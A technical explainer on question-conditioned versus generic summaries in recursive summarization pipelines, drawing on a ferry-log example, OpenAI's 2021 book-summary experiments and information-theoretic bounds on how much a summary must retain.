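# Passing the Final Question Down to the Lowest Summarizers in Recursive Pipelines

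## How a recursive summarization pipeline works and where the question can enter

Recursive summarization condenses a text that is too long for a language model to handle well in one reading. A program cuts the text into pieces, a model summarizes each piece, and further rounds of summarizing merge the summaries until one short text remains. Researchers have applied it to whole novels, and many AI research assistants condense web pages in a similar way before they answer.

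Often the final output has to answer a particular question. The designer then has to decide whether to give that question to the lowest summarizers, which read the original text. If they receive it, they can keep the details relevant to it, but they have to run again for the next question. Without it, they can produce one set of summaries to use for every question, but those summaries may leave out a detail that an answer needs.

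### Why long texts go through layers

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Some current models accept a million tokens, more than most books contain, but their performance drops well before the window is full. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell by a similar amount each time the length doubled, and beyond that some dropped abruptly. The drop depends on the task. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall of stated facts stayed fairly stable between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while state tracking (following how something changes over the course of a text) got steadily worse.

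Long inputs also cost more, and on frontier open-weight models the cost can be up to seven times as high, according to *You don't need long context* (2026). The paper also found that models lose little or no accuracy when a program keeps compacting their context. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting division of labour in "Deep Research" assistants and the coding tool Claude Code, where a smaller model condenses the raw material and a larger one reads the condensed version and answers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split the work partly so that people could check it, since a person can quickly judge the summary of a passage without having read the book.

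### From text to answer on a small example

Suppose a ferry operator keeps a maintenance log of 8,000 words, 1,000 for each month from January to August. The final question, which the top of the pipeline must answer, is why the ferry lost power on 14 June. Two entries together explain the failure. In March the usual fuel filters were out of stock, so the mechanic fitted one with a finer mesh. In June, after the engines had stopped, he found the finer filter clogged. The March entry is a bridge fact, meaning a fact that matters to the question only in combination with a fact from another part of the text.

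The program cuts the log into eight chunks, one per month. Eight leaves, the lowest summarizing steps, each read one chunk and write a 100-word summary. Only the leaves read the log itself. Two merging steps then each combine four of those summaries into another 100-word summary, one for January to April and the other for May to August. The top step reads these two summaries and writes the answer. In total, the pipeline has eleven steps, each one call to a model, in three layers (a layer is all the steps at the same height).

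The compression ratio is a step's input length divided by its output length. It is 10 to 1 at the leaves and 4 to 1 at the merging steps, so the top step receives 200 words, a fortieth of the log.

Programmers call this a map-reduce pipeline. The map phase processes every chunk separately, and the reduce phase combines the outputs. *ToM* (2025) traces the idea to MapReduce, a scheme for large-scale data processing that Dean and Ghemawat described in 2008. In *LLM×MapReduce* (2024), Zhou, Li and colleagues credit the software library LangChain with bringing it to language models. They call the middle rounds "collapse" and repeat them until the summaries fit in the model's context window.

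### Where the question can enter

In the simplest design, all eleven steps write generic summaries, meaning summaries written without any question in view. The result is a short account of eight months that mentions routine upkeep, a passed safety inspection, and a power outage in June. A reader who wants to know what caused the outage learns only that it happened.

Giving the question only to the top step changes less than one might expect. The March leaf's 100-word summary covers the inspection and some new life rafts but omits the filter. The June leaf's summary includes the clogged filter, but the merging step above it had to fit four months into 100 words, and it kept the outage and dropped the mechanic's finding. The top step therefore receives the precise question with 200 words of summary that do not contain the answer.

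If the merging steps also receive the question, the pipeline keeps half of the explanation. The step for May to August retains the mention of the clogged filter, so the pipeline answers that a clogged filter stopped the engines. The answer doesn't explain why the filter clogged, because the March leaf summary was written without the question and left the filter out.

With the question at every leaf as well, each step writes a question-conditioned summary. The March leaf now has a reason to keep anything about engines and fuel, and it will probably keep the filter, though nothing in the March entries hints at later trouble. Zhou and colleagues built their system this way. In their notation the query *Q* goes into every call:

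$$s_i = f_{\text{map}}(x_i, Q), \qquad c_j = f_{\text{collapse}}(g_j, Q), \qquad a = f_{\text{reduce}}(\{c_1, \dots, c_K\}, Q)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a chunk, *s<sub>i</sub>* the leaf's output, *g<sub>j</sub>* a group of such outputs, *c<sub>j</sub>* the merged version of that group, and *a* the answer. A leaf that finds nothing relevant in its chunk returns "NO INFORMATION", and later steps ignore that output. An uneventful August would take up no room in the merging step. The same rule could drop relevant information from March, since a leaf that doesn't connect a filter with a power failure will also return "NO INFORMATION".

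The system, running on Llama 3 70B with an effective window of only 8,000 tokens, averaged 68.66 on InfiniteBench, where inputs average more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4 averaged 57.34. The score shows that the design works, but not how much the question contributes. To measure the effect of individual parts, Zhou and colleagues removed the structured format of the leaves' reports and the calibration of their confidence scores, but they kept the question.

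The remaining option is for the step above to set a narrower sub-question. Wu and colleagues describe the general scheme, in which a parent task is broken down into simpler tasks whose answers help with the parent. In their example, a research report on climate change interventions eventually leads to the sub-question "How effective is reducing food waste?" For the ferry, the top step might request every change to the engines or the fuel system before 14 June, which would give the March leaf a basis for deciding whether a filter matters. But the top step has to produce the right sub-question before it has read anything. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes LongAgent, a system in which a leader agent conducts a discussion among member agents that hold one chunk each, which leaves room for follow-up questions. Wu and colleagues needed none of this for their novels, because a fixed rule divided the text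 and every step had the same task, to summarize.

### Why a higher layer cannot restore what a lower one dropped

Once the March leaf has omitted the filter, a better prompt or a larger model higher up cannot recover it, because the upper steps have only the leaf's 100 words to work from. This is an example of the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that further processing of a signal cannot add information about its source. A strong model may still write that an unsuitable filter probably caused the outage, since unsuitable filters can cause engine trouble. Here the guess would happen to be right, but the operator could not tell it from a finding.

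The experiments of He and colleagues are consistent with this. On LongHealth, a set of questions about synthetic patient records, enlarging the condensing model from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by only 12%. The 70-billion model may already have been good enough at answering, so this comparison doesn't prove that information was lost. Their error analysis gives more direct evidence. The condensing models were given the question throughout, yet 33.3% of the errors in the condensing step were summaries with no answer in them and 30.4% were summaries that omitted necessary details. The rest contained a wrong answer.

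*An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) found the same limit with page images. The study split long documents into chunks of at most 100 pages, asked the question of each chunk, and merged the candidate answers in a reduce step. This scored 0.193, about the same as sending the whole document at once. The study concludes that the reduce step cannot recover evidence that the model did not find in any chunk.

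There are ways around the limit. A fact that appears in several months of the log has several chances to be included in a summary. A pipeline can also send a new sub-question down to the leaves, which then reread the original text, where the filter is still mentioned.

### The question inside a generic summary

A leaf without a question still has to discard nine-tenths of its chunk, so it needs some standard for choosing what to keep. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, called the idea of a general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, a will-o'-the-wisp. She argued that even a summary that merely mirrors its source rests on hidden assumptions, such as that its readers know as much about the subject as the source's readers. A leaf without a question works in what she called a "floating" situation, as opposed to a "tied" one, in which the summarizer knows who will use the summary,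 for what and when.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarize texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then checked which questions the summaries of each length could still answer. With abstracts of clinical trials, the focus of the study and the condition under treatment survived even at 10 words, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly at 100 words or more. Each model's ranking of questions hardly changed from run to run (an average correlation of 0.98) but matched the ratings of human experts weakly (0.24). All three physicians gave the statistical results five points out of five, while the score inferred from what one model's summaries kept was 2.5. The experts also disagreed among themselves, so their ratings aren't a definitive standard. The stability of the rankings may be a bigger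 problem for a summary tree, because if every leaf applies the same ranking, every leaf drops the same kind of fact, and merging more summaries doesn't make up for the omission.

Xu and Lapata (2022), in *Document Summarization with Latent Queries*, built this view into a model. They treat every summary as the response to a query, which a user states in query-focused summarization and which stays hidden, or latent, in the generic kind. Each token of the document *x* gets a variable that is 1 if the token belongs to the query and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a summary *y* is then a sum over all possible hidden queries *z*:

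$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)$$

No dataset records the hidden queries, so Xu and Lapata infer them from finished summaries. They treat the longest sequence of tokens shared by a document and its summary as evidence of the query. Given a real query, the program sets the probability of the matching document tokens to 1, without retraining. Their earlier paper, *Generating Query Focused Summaries from Query-Free Resources* (2020), converted generic summaries into stand-in queries for training.

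The latent-query model was trained only on generic news summaries. On Debatepedia, where the queries are debating questions, it scored 23.5 on ROUGE-1, a count of words shared with a reference summary, against 21.4 for BART, which it extends. In one removal test, however, Xu and Lapata did not feed the real query into the model's estimate, and ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.1 to 0.6 points on three benchmarks and rose by 0.1 on two. The guessed queries may already have been close to the real ones, or word overlap may be too coarse to show the difference. The Debatepedia documents also average just 66 tokens, so there is little to leave out.

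*LMGQS* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes the hidden queries explicit. It uses the language model InstructGPT to read documents with their ordinary summaries and write a question that each summary sentence answers. Four existing datasets yielded 1,138,077 triples of document, query and summary. The CNN and Daily Mail articles average 678 words and their summaries 52, a compression ratio of 13 to 1, which is close to that of the leaf summaries in the ferry example.

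These queries are reconstructions, and the same summary sentence can answer different questions. A sentence about a woman's new book on finding one's passion at work could answer "What is her book about?" or "Has she released a book?", and the choice depended on the prompt. When the prompt's worked example used "what" or "who" questions, about 99% of the generated questions took that form; when it used yes/no questions, 90 to 96% were yes/no questions. So we can't say that each generic summary has one true query behind it, though it is clearer which questions the summary cannot answer.

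The reconstructions were still useful. A BART model trained on them scored 25.4 on ROUGE-1 for MultiOpEd, a set of news editorials with queries, compared with 17.9 for one trained on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries without queries. LMGQS also draws on three other datasets, so the queries may not account for the whole gap.

### What each arrangement costs

A pipeline with a generic tree therefore answers every later question from the same summaries, which were not written for that question. Designers accept this because they can build the tree at index time, before any question arrives, and leave very little work for query time, after one has arrived. Spreading the work of writing one set of summaries over all the questions that use it is called amortization.

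Let a tree have *N* steps, and let people ask *k* questions of the same text. Conditioning every step on the question means running the whole tree each time, which takes *kN* calls. A generic tree needs its *N* − 1 lower steps once and then one call at the top for each question, so about *N* + *k* in all. The exact saving is (*k* − 1)(*N* − 1) calls. For the ferry log, with *N* = 11, twenty questions give these figures:

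| Where the question enters | Calls for *k* questions | Calls for 20 questions | Words read for 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top step only | 10 + *k* | 30 | 12,800 |
| Top and merging steps | 8 + 3*k* | 68 | 28,000 |
| Every step | 11*k* | 220 | 180,000 |
| Every step, as sub-questions from above | 14*k* | 280 | about 180,000 |

The last row assumes one extra call at each of the three upper steps to write the sub-questions. The leaves process eight-ninths of the text, so conditioning only the steps above them takes little compute. In the ferry example, doing so recovered half of the explanation. The user also waits longer for a fully conditioned tree, which needs three successive calls even if all the leaves run in parallel, than for a generic tree that is already built, which needs one.

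With a single question, both designs take *N* calls, so neither saves any. If no question ever comes, the *N* − 1 calls used to build the generic tree are wasted, while the conditioned tree requires none.

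## OpenAI's book summaries with and without the question

In 2021 Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built summary trees for whole novels. They built nearly all of them without a question, but for a sample of 100 questions they added the question to the prompt at every step. The comparison takes up only two paragraphs in an appendix because the project was about something else. It is still informative, since the model and the tree stayed the same and only the prompt changed.

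### Why OpenAI summarized novels

OpenAI announced the work in *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), which presents it as research on the alignment problem, or how to make AI systems act as people intend. As models take on harder tasks, people find it harder to judge the results and may miss subtle faults. Methods that would let people keep supervising models despite this are called scalable oversight.

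OpenAI's labelers, who were paid to write and rate summaries, took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarize it. A single step of a summary tree took them less than a fiftieth of that time. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time needed for 100,000 single-step labels, labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

OpenAI used GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters. Its context window was 2,048 tokens, so a 100,000-word novel was about 60 times too long for it. Labelers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Later they picked the better of two model summaries, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write the kind labelers preferred.

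### The tree for one book

A fixed program cut each book into chunks of about 600 tokens, and each leaf summarized one chunk in at most 128 tokens. The next layer merged 10 to 13 leaf summaries at a time into summaries of at most 192 tokens. Each step above that merged up to eight summaries into one of at most 384 tokens. An average book produced about 200 leaves and 20 steps in the next layer, and most trees had four layers. If the third layer took three steps and the top layer took one, that makes about 224 calls to the model. The leaves covered about 120,000 tokens and the final summary had at most 384, a compression of more than 300 to 1, compared with 40 to 1 in the ferry example.

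Unlike the ferry leaves, each step here received its own text along with the summaries already written at the same depth for earlier parts of the book, which Wu and colleagues call the "previous context". A leaf in the middle of a novel could therefore find out who the characters were. The program included as many of these summaries as fitted and dropped the oldest. After a 600-token chunk and space for the output, the window had room for about ten full-length leaf summaries, or roughly the preceding 5% of the book. The team also tried including the preceding text unsummarized, but that worked worse because the window was short.

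Previous context also makes the tree slower, because a leaf has to wait for the summaries before it. And it only carries information forward, so in the ferry log, the June leaf would receive the March summary, but the March leaf would receive nothing about June.

The labelers' instructions matter just as much for what the leaves kept. Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step. For a merging step, that text was a handful of summaries rather than the book, so a merged summary could get full marks even if the leaves below had left out something essential. In reinforcement learning, too, each step was a separate episode and no reward passed from one step to another, so the training never taught a leaf which details would be useful higher up. The guidelines also told labelers to mark a summary down for including small details without good reason. That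 is sensible advice for a plot summary, but answering a later question may require one of those details.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to judge each summary against all the original text it covered. They decided against it because their models had short context windows and the labelers' task would have become harder.

The team tested the finished summaries on 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training, and had two labelers read each book. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any single kind of step, as one would expect if each layer adds errors. Labelers often complained that a summary missed the essence of the story, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

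### Answering questions from generic summaries

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a separate model could answer questions from the summaries. They used the dataset from *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), which has about 30 questions for each of 1,567 books and film scripts. The reference answers average fewer than five tokens. The model, the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA, received the question and the generic summaries, but not the book.

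The main measure was ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a reference by finding the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has *ℓ* words, the answer *m* and the reference *n*, the version that weights precision and recall equally is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\ell}{m + n}, \qquad P = \frac{\ell}{m}, \quad R = \frac{\ell}{n}$$

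Papers usually multiply the result by 100. One NarrativeQA question is about the fatal injury in the film *Jacob's Ladder*, and the reference answer, misspelling included, is "A bayonete stabbing to his gut". If only exact word matches count, the correct reply "He is stabbed in the stomach with a bayonet" scores 13 because it shares only the word "a" with the reference. The wrong reply "A gunshot to his gut" scores 73. NarrativeQA has two reference answers for each question, which helps a little. But Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) found in *LiteraryQA* that all measures based on word overlap agree poorly with people's judgments of which systems are better.

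The table gives the results, along with METEOR, a related measure that can also credit synonyms and different forms of a word.

| What the answering model read | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| The top summary | 18.47 | 9.04 |
| All summaries from the layer below the top | 21.03 | 10.52 |
| Passages that a search found in the original text (best earlier system) | 32.0 | 11.1 |

The last merging step alone lowered ROUGE-L by 2.6 points. The comparison with Izacard and Grave's earlier system is harder to interpret. That system uses the question to search the original text for relevant passages, so its 11-point lead could come from knowing the question while reading. But it also uses a different answering model, and Wu and colleagues found that their own scores fell substantially with smaller answering models. The lead almost disappears on METEOR. OpenAI amended its original claim about NarrativeQA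 after learning of earlier work with better results.

Generic summaries also have an advantage on NarrativeQA because its question writers worked from summaries. Kočiský and colleagues gave the writers Wikipedia plot summaries of about 650 tokens, without showing them the stories, to avoid questions that a single sentence of the story could answer. Almost every question is therefore about something that a Wikipedia editor thought worth including in a short summary. A generic summary would probably be less helpful for a question about a filter in a maintenance log.

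### The question at every step

To compare results with and without the question, Wu and colleagues reran the whole tree with an instruction added after the text at each step. The instruction was to answer the question from the passage or, if the passage held no answer, to summarize whatever was relevant. The summarizing model had no training for this task.

The authors then checked by hand whether the output at the top of the tree answered the question. When every step included the question, 29 of 100 questions were answerable, meaning the answer clearly agreed with at least one reference. Another 8 were partly answerable or answerable by inference. With the generic trees, 10 were answerable and another 12 were partly answerable or answerable by inference. The outputs from the trees given the question still tended to contain some irrelevant plot summary.

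A rough 95% interval for the difference of 19 percentage points, treating the two sets of results as independent samples, is

$$0.19 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{100} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} \approx 0.19 \pm 0.11$$

The true difference could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 points. Both designs seem to have faced the same questions, so the samples are probably not independent. In that case the margin of error depends on how many questions both designs answered, which the paper doesn't report. It would lie between 8 and 12 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Counting partial answers as well gives 37 against 22, a difference of 15 points with an interval from about 3 to 27. Some of the benefit therefore came from turning partial answers into full ones. If several questions concerned the same book, all these intervals should be wider.

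Wu and colleagues call the method "quite expensive". Answering 30 questions about one book takes 30 × 224 = 6,720 calls when summaries are conditioned on each question, compared with 223 + 30 = 253 when they are generic. The leaf calls process 3.6 million tokens with conditioned summaries and 120,000 with generic ones.

The computation required may also explain why the sample was so small. The NarrativeQA test set has 10,557 questions on 355 stories, which average about 58,000 tokens, or just under 100 leaves. Conditioning every leaf on every question would have taken about a million leaf calls, compared with about 34,000 for the generic trees.

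### Other explanations for the gain

The result fits the idea that leaves without the question discard details the answer needs, but the experiment can't show that this was the cause, because Wu and colleagues added the question to the leaves, the merging steps and the top at once. The last merging step of the generic tree lowered ROUGE-L by 2.6 points, so adding the question at the top alone would probably have recovered some of the lost answers. The team would have needed a third set of trees, with the question in every step except the leaves, to find out how much the leaves contributed.

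The generic trees were also at a disadvantage because the question appeared nowhere in them, not even at the top. A designer who wanted to reuse summaries would at least give the question to the last step, as the team did in the ROUGE-L test. In that test, the answering model also did better with summaries from the layer below the top, but the comparison of 100 questions seems to have used only the top summaries.

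The authors graded the answers themselves, and they don't mention hiding which design had produced each output. Hiding it would have been hard, since a text written to answer a question looks different from a plot summary. The reference answers are only a few words long, which limits how much generous grading could affect the results, but deciding whether an answer "clearly" agrees with the reference still takes judgment.

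The most awkward alternative explanation is memory from training. Wu and colleagues also gave NarrativeQA questions to the ordinary GPT-3 with a few worked examples but no summary. The 175-billion-parameter version got the best results to date on every measure except ROUGE-L, where it came very close. GPT-3 had evidently learned a lot about these books and films in training, and the summarizing model was a fine-tuned GPT-3. In another test, the team changed the names of many characters in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort, but the model still turned "you-know-who" into "Voldemort".

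Memory could help a generic tree too, but a question helps the model recall one specific fact. The question about *Jacob's Ladder* names Jacob and mentions a fatal injury, which might be enough for the model to answer with the bayonet even without the script. So some of the 19 extra answers may have come from GPT-3's training data. The team avoided this problem in the main evaluation by using books from 2020. Repeating the question test on those books, or giving the model a question with the wrong book, would have shown how much memory contributed.

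Some of the books were the wrong texts. While grading, the authors noticed that a substantial share of NarrativeQA questions didn't seem to be about the supplied text. *L-Eval* (2023) reports the same problem, including questions about a main character who never appears in the text. Bonomo and colleagues checked all 177 books in the test set and found 8 that didn't match their summaries, which affected 320 questions, or 6% of those about books. They did not check the film scripts, the other half of the set.

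Mismatches like these lower both scores and barely change the difference. If 6 of the 100 questions belonged to the wrong text and all 6 went unanswered, the true difference would be 20 points instead of 19. The mismatches could also have tested memory, because a tree's answer about a book it never received must come from memory or a guess. The paper doesn't report those cases separately.

### Late clues, faint themes and a misread dance

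Wu and colleagues give three examples of what their trees could not do. Passing the question down would help with each to a different degree.

In a mystery novel, an early detail may become important only much later. The leaf that reads the early chapter has no reason to keep it, and previous context doesn't help because it covers only earlier text. Giving the leaf the question "Who is the murderer?" helps if the detail looks suspicious, but the leaf may still leave out an innocent-looking detail, which is a bridge fact like the ferry's finer filter.

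A theme can also be spread thinly over a whole book, as when one character slowly comes to resent another. Each sign may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme can disappear from the tree even though a human reader would consider it central. The question should help most with themes like this. If every leaf summarizer has to look for signs of resentment, each can report the small sign in its passage, and the merging steps can combine them.

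The third example is a misreading. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the leaf received only 600 tokens of the text and the earlier summaries, and it wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Giving the leaf the question wouldn't correct this. If the question were "Who proposes to Elizabeth?", it might even make things worse, because the mistake would look like an answer and every step above would probably keep it.

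### Passing down a sub-task instead

The paper's appendix also has pseudocode for the design in which a step writes sub-tasks for the steps below it. Each step starts with a task and a list of answered sub-tasks. It either answers the task or names one more sub-task. The same procedure carries out that sub-task, splitting it further if necessary, and adds the answer to the list. Because the step requests sub-tasks one at a time, each can build on the earlier answers.

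This order matters in the ferry example. The first sub-task from the top step could be to find out what the mechanic found after the engines stopped on 14 June, which was that the finer fuel filter was clogged. The next could then be to find out when and why the ferry got a finer filter, and the March leaf can answer that without guessing how the filter relates to a power failure. Only the first sub-task has to be written before any of the log has been read. However, this approach requires a second pass over the log, which can't start until the first has finished.

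The book summarizer never chose its own sub-tasks, and Wu and colleagues left open whether a model could learn to choose them for real work.

The general scheme, iterated amplification, comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and writes a sub-question. A copy of a model answers it, the person writes another, and after a fixed number of rounds the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a better assistant, so the person and the model can answer harder questions together, and the cycle repeats.

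Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small algorithmic tasks. One used a permutation, a rule that maps each number from 1 to 64 to a number in that range, with no two mapped to the same number. To find where a number ends up after eight applications, one can ask where it is after four, and then where that result goes after four more. Nobody can write the second question without the answer to the first. A hand-written algorithm split the questions instead of a person, so Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can divide up real problems this way.

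Their system also saved work by encoding the material, such as the full list of facts about the permutation, without the question. It then reused that encoding for many questions and sub-questions, which made training about ten times as fast. But unlike a generic summary tree, the encoder kept a representation of every fact, and the model could consult all of them once it had the question.

### What later studies changed

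Merging chunk summaries in rounds is still common. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), which tests summaries of particular aspects of a book, used it as one of two standard workflows for books that exceed a model's context window. The other keeps a single summary and updates it after each chunk.

Bonomo and colleagues removed films, plays, non-narrative texts and mismatched books from the NarrativeQA test set, then had a language model correct the remaining questions and answers. It changed 1,608 of 4,223 (38%), though many of the changes were only rewordings. They also recommend having a language model judge the answers, because its rankings of systems can closely match human rankings. The ROUGE-L scores from 2021 are therefore weak evidence about small differences, such as the one between the top summary and the layer below it. The hand-graded comparison doesn't rely on ROUGE-L, but it uses the same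 faulty questions.

*DTCRS* (Luo, Jian and colleagues, 2026) also builds a new tree for each question. A model first decides whether the question needs information from several parts of a document. If it does, the model splits it into sub-questions, and the program groups chunks of text around these sub-questions, then summarizes each group. On NarrativeQA, this method scored 26.0 on ROUGE-L, compared with 25.0 for a generic tree and 26.5 for ordinary passage search without a tree.

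The new system's score is weak evidence on whether question-conditioned summaries are better, though it seems to contradict the result from 2021. The system classified almost all NarrativeQA questions as simple and used ordinary passage search for them, so it hardly built any trees. Luo and colleagues blame the dataset for the score, saying that it consists mostly of simple questions such as "Who is Eve?". Kočiský and colleagues had said that most of their questions require several paragraphs of the story, but they based this on a small check of three films.

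Its results on other datasets are more relevant. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, the question-specific trees scored 58.5 on F1 (another measure of word overlap), against 55.7 for generic trees. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, their accuracy was 74.7%, against 67.6%. In a QASPER test with a smaller model, F1 fell from 44.5 to 37.5 when Luo and colleagues removed the part that splits the question. This suggests that the question helps when it shapes the lower part of a tree. But in these trees the question determines which chunks are summarized together, and the answering model can still receive original chunks alongside the summaries, so it remains unknown how much of the gain in the 2021 experiment came from the leaves.

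## How much a summary must keep when the question is unknown

Experiments on real summary trees change several things at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of hiding the question. For an idealized leaf, one can calculate that effect using communication complexity, a branch of computer science that studies how many bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem together.

### The index problem

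Alice has a string of *n* random bits and sends Bob a single message of *m* bits. Bob then wants to know one bit of her string, but Alice can't predict which one, and Bob can't write back to tell her. Computer scientists call this the index problem because Bob's question is a position, or index, in the string. Alice corresponds to a leaf that summarizes without seeing the question, and Bob to the top step of the tree.

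Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, worked out how short the message can be if Bob must recover any bit he chooses with probability at least *p*:

$$m \ge (1 - H(p))\,n, \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The binary entropy, *H*(*p*), measures in bits how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. For *p* = 0.9 it is about 0.469, so Alice has to send at least 531 bits of a 1,000-bit string for Bob to answer with 90% accuracy. If she knew the question, she could send one bit and Bob would always be right. When she doesn't know it, the minimum falls to 189 bits for 75% accuracy and 29 for 60%, and rises to 919 for 99%.

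The proof uses the fact that a message of *m* bits carries at most *m* bits of information about the string. Bob could use the same message to guess every bit in turn. Each guess is right with probability at least *p*, which leaves him with at most *H*(*p*) bits of uncertainty about that position and at most *H*(*p*)*n* about the whole string. He started with *n* bits of uncertainty, so *m* must be at least *n* − *H*(*p*)*n*. A message that lets Bob answer any one question must therefore contain most of the answers to all the others.

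Ambainis and colleagues were mainly interested in quantum messages, where this argument fails because reading one bit disturbs the rest. Nayak (1999), in *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes*, proved the same bound for quantum messages, which rules out packing a whole telephone directory into a few quantum bits and still being able to look up any single number. According to *Getting almost all the bits from a quantum random access code* (2025), a single measurement of such a message recovers most of the string, on average at least 82% of it when *p* is 0.9.

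Only an unusual kind of summary can get close to the bound. In Ambainis and colleagues' method, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a list of strings, chosen so that every possible string differs from one on the list in at most about a tenth of its bits. Alice sends the position on the list of the string closest to hers. With random scrambling to spread the errors evenly, this takes at most about 70 bits more than the bound for a 1,000-bit string. Bob gets a copy of the whole string with about a tenth of the bits wrong, and he can't tell which ones.

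A summary writer keeps some facts intact and drops the others, which is less efficient. At 10 to 1 compression, as in the leaves of the ferry example, the bound allows about 68% accuracy. If Alice copies 100 of her 1,000 bits and Bob guesses the rest, he is right 55% of the time. But few people would want a maintenance summary that covers every entry and gets a third of them wrong, so we should expect useful summaries to fall short of the bound.

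The bound measures information rather than words, so the figure of 531 in 1,000 doesn't translate directly to text. A log that repeats "oil level normal" every morning contains far fewer independent facts than sentences, and a model can guess some facts from general knowledge. But the length of a generic summary must still grow in proportion to the number of independent facts someone might ask about. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) applies the same result to the memory of language models, in a task where the model reads a list of paired items before being told which one to recall. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) applies it to the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

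### Betting on the likely questions

Alice's task is so expensive because she has to serve every question equally well. The designer of a summary tree usually has some idea of what people will ask. *Cryptography in a Quantum World* (2008) extends the bound to codes in which each entry has its own probability of recovery. For single bits, the proof above then gives

$$m \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - H(p_i)\bigr)$$

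Suppose 90% of the questions are about 100 of the 1,000 bits. Alice might aim for 99% accuracy on those 100 and 60% on the other 900. The bound then falls from 531 bits to 118, and Bob's average accuracy rises to about 95%.

A hedged summary, meaning a generic summary written on purpose to serve many likely questions instead of one, relies on the same idea. The arithmetic is simpler with whole facts. Let a chunk contain 20 facts, let the leaf's summary have room for four, and let each question be about one fact. The question distribution gives the probability *q<sub>i</sub>* that someone asks about fact *i*. The coverage of a summary *S*, which is the probability that it contains the answer, is then

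$$C(S) = \sum_{i \in S} q_i$$

If all 20 questions are equally likely, any four facts give a coverage of 4/20, or 20%. Interest is rarely that even. A common pattern is that the *i*-th most popular item gets a share proportional to 1/*i*, so that the second gets half as many questions as the first and the third gets a third as many. With this distribution, a leaf that keeps the four most popular facts has a coverage of

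$$\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14}{1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{20}} \approx \frac{2.083}{3.598} \approx 58\%$$

To do this, the leaf needs the right ranking. If the forecast reverses the order, the leaf keeps the four facts people ask about least, and coverage falls to about 6%. A bad forecast can therefore be worse than none, since four facts picked at random give 20% coverage on average whatever people ask.

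The forecast doesn't have to be very reliable. Following it beats picking facts at random as long as it is right more than 27% of the time, even if it is exactly reversed the rest of the time. A leaf could also keep only the top two facts in the forecast and pick two more at random. Coverage is then 48% if the forecast is right and 14% if it is reversed. Compared with following the forecast for all four facts, that is 10 points lower in the first case and 8 points higher in the second.

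Some answers also matter more than others. If a correct answer about fact *i* is worth *v<sub>i</sub>*, the leaf should keep the four facts with the highest *q<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*. In the ferry log, the safety inspection might be the fourth most popular fact for March and the finer fuel filter might be the tenth. People then ask about the inspection 2.5 times as often, so the leaf should keep the filter instead only if a correct answer about it is worth more than 2.5 times as much. It probably is, because the filter explains a power failure at sea, but the March leaf doesn't have that information. When facts differ in length, a sensible rule is to compare their *q<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>* per word, although whole facts may not fill the space exactly.

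A bridge fact is useful only in combination with another fact, which the analysis above doesn't account for. Explaining the power failure requires both the March and the June entry. If each leaf keeps four of its 20 facts at random, each entry has a 20% chance of surviving, and there is only a 4% chance that both do. Even a leaf that ranked the questions about its own month perfectly could drop its half of the explanation.

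### Best on average or best in the worst case

The summary with the four most popular facts has the highest average coverage, but it never contains the answer to a question about the fifth. For some purposes that is unacceptable, and the designer would rather maximize the chance of answering whichever question is least likely to be answered. Any fixed choice of four facts scores zero by this standard, because it leaves 16 questions without an answer. A random choice gives every question a 20% chance. No method that keeps whole facts can guarantee more, since the 20 facts' chances of being kept add up to four. If interest follows the 1/*i* pattern, though, the random choice has average coverage 38 points lower than the four most popular facts.

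Ambainis and colleagues give a small example of the same conflict. Alice has two bits and can send one. If she always sends the first, Bob is right 75% of the time on average, because he knows that bit and guesses the other. But no ordinary one-bit message gives him a better than even chance on each bit for every pair she might have.

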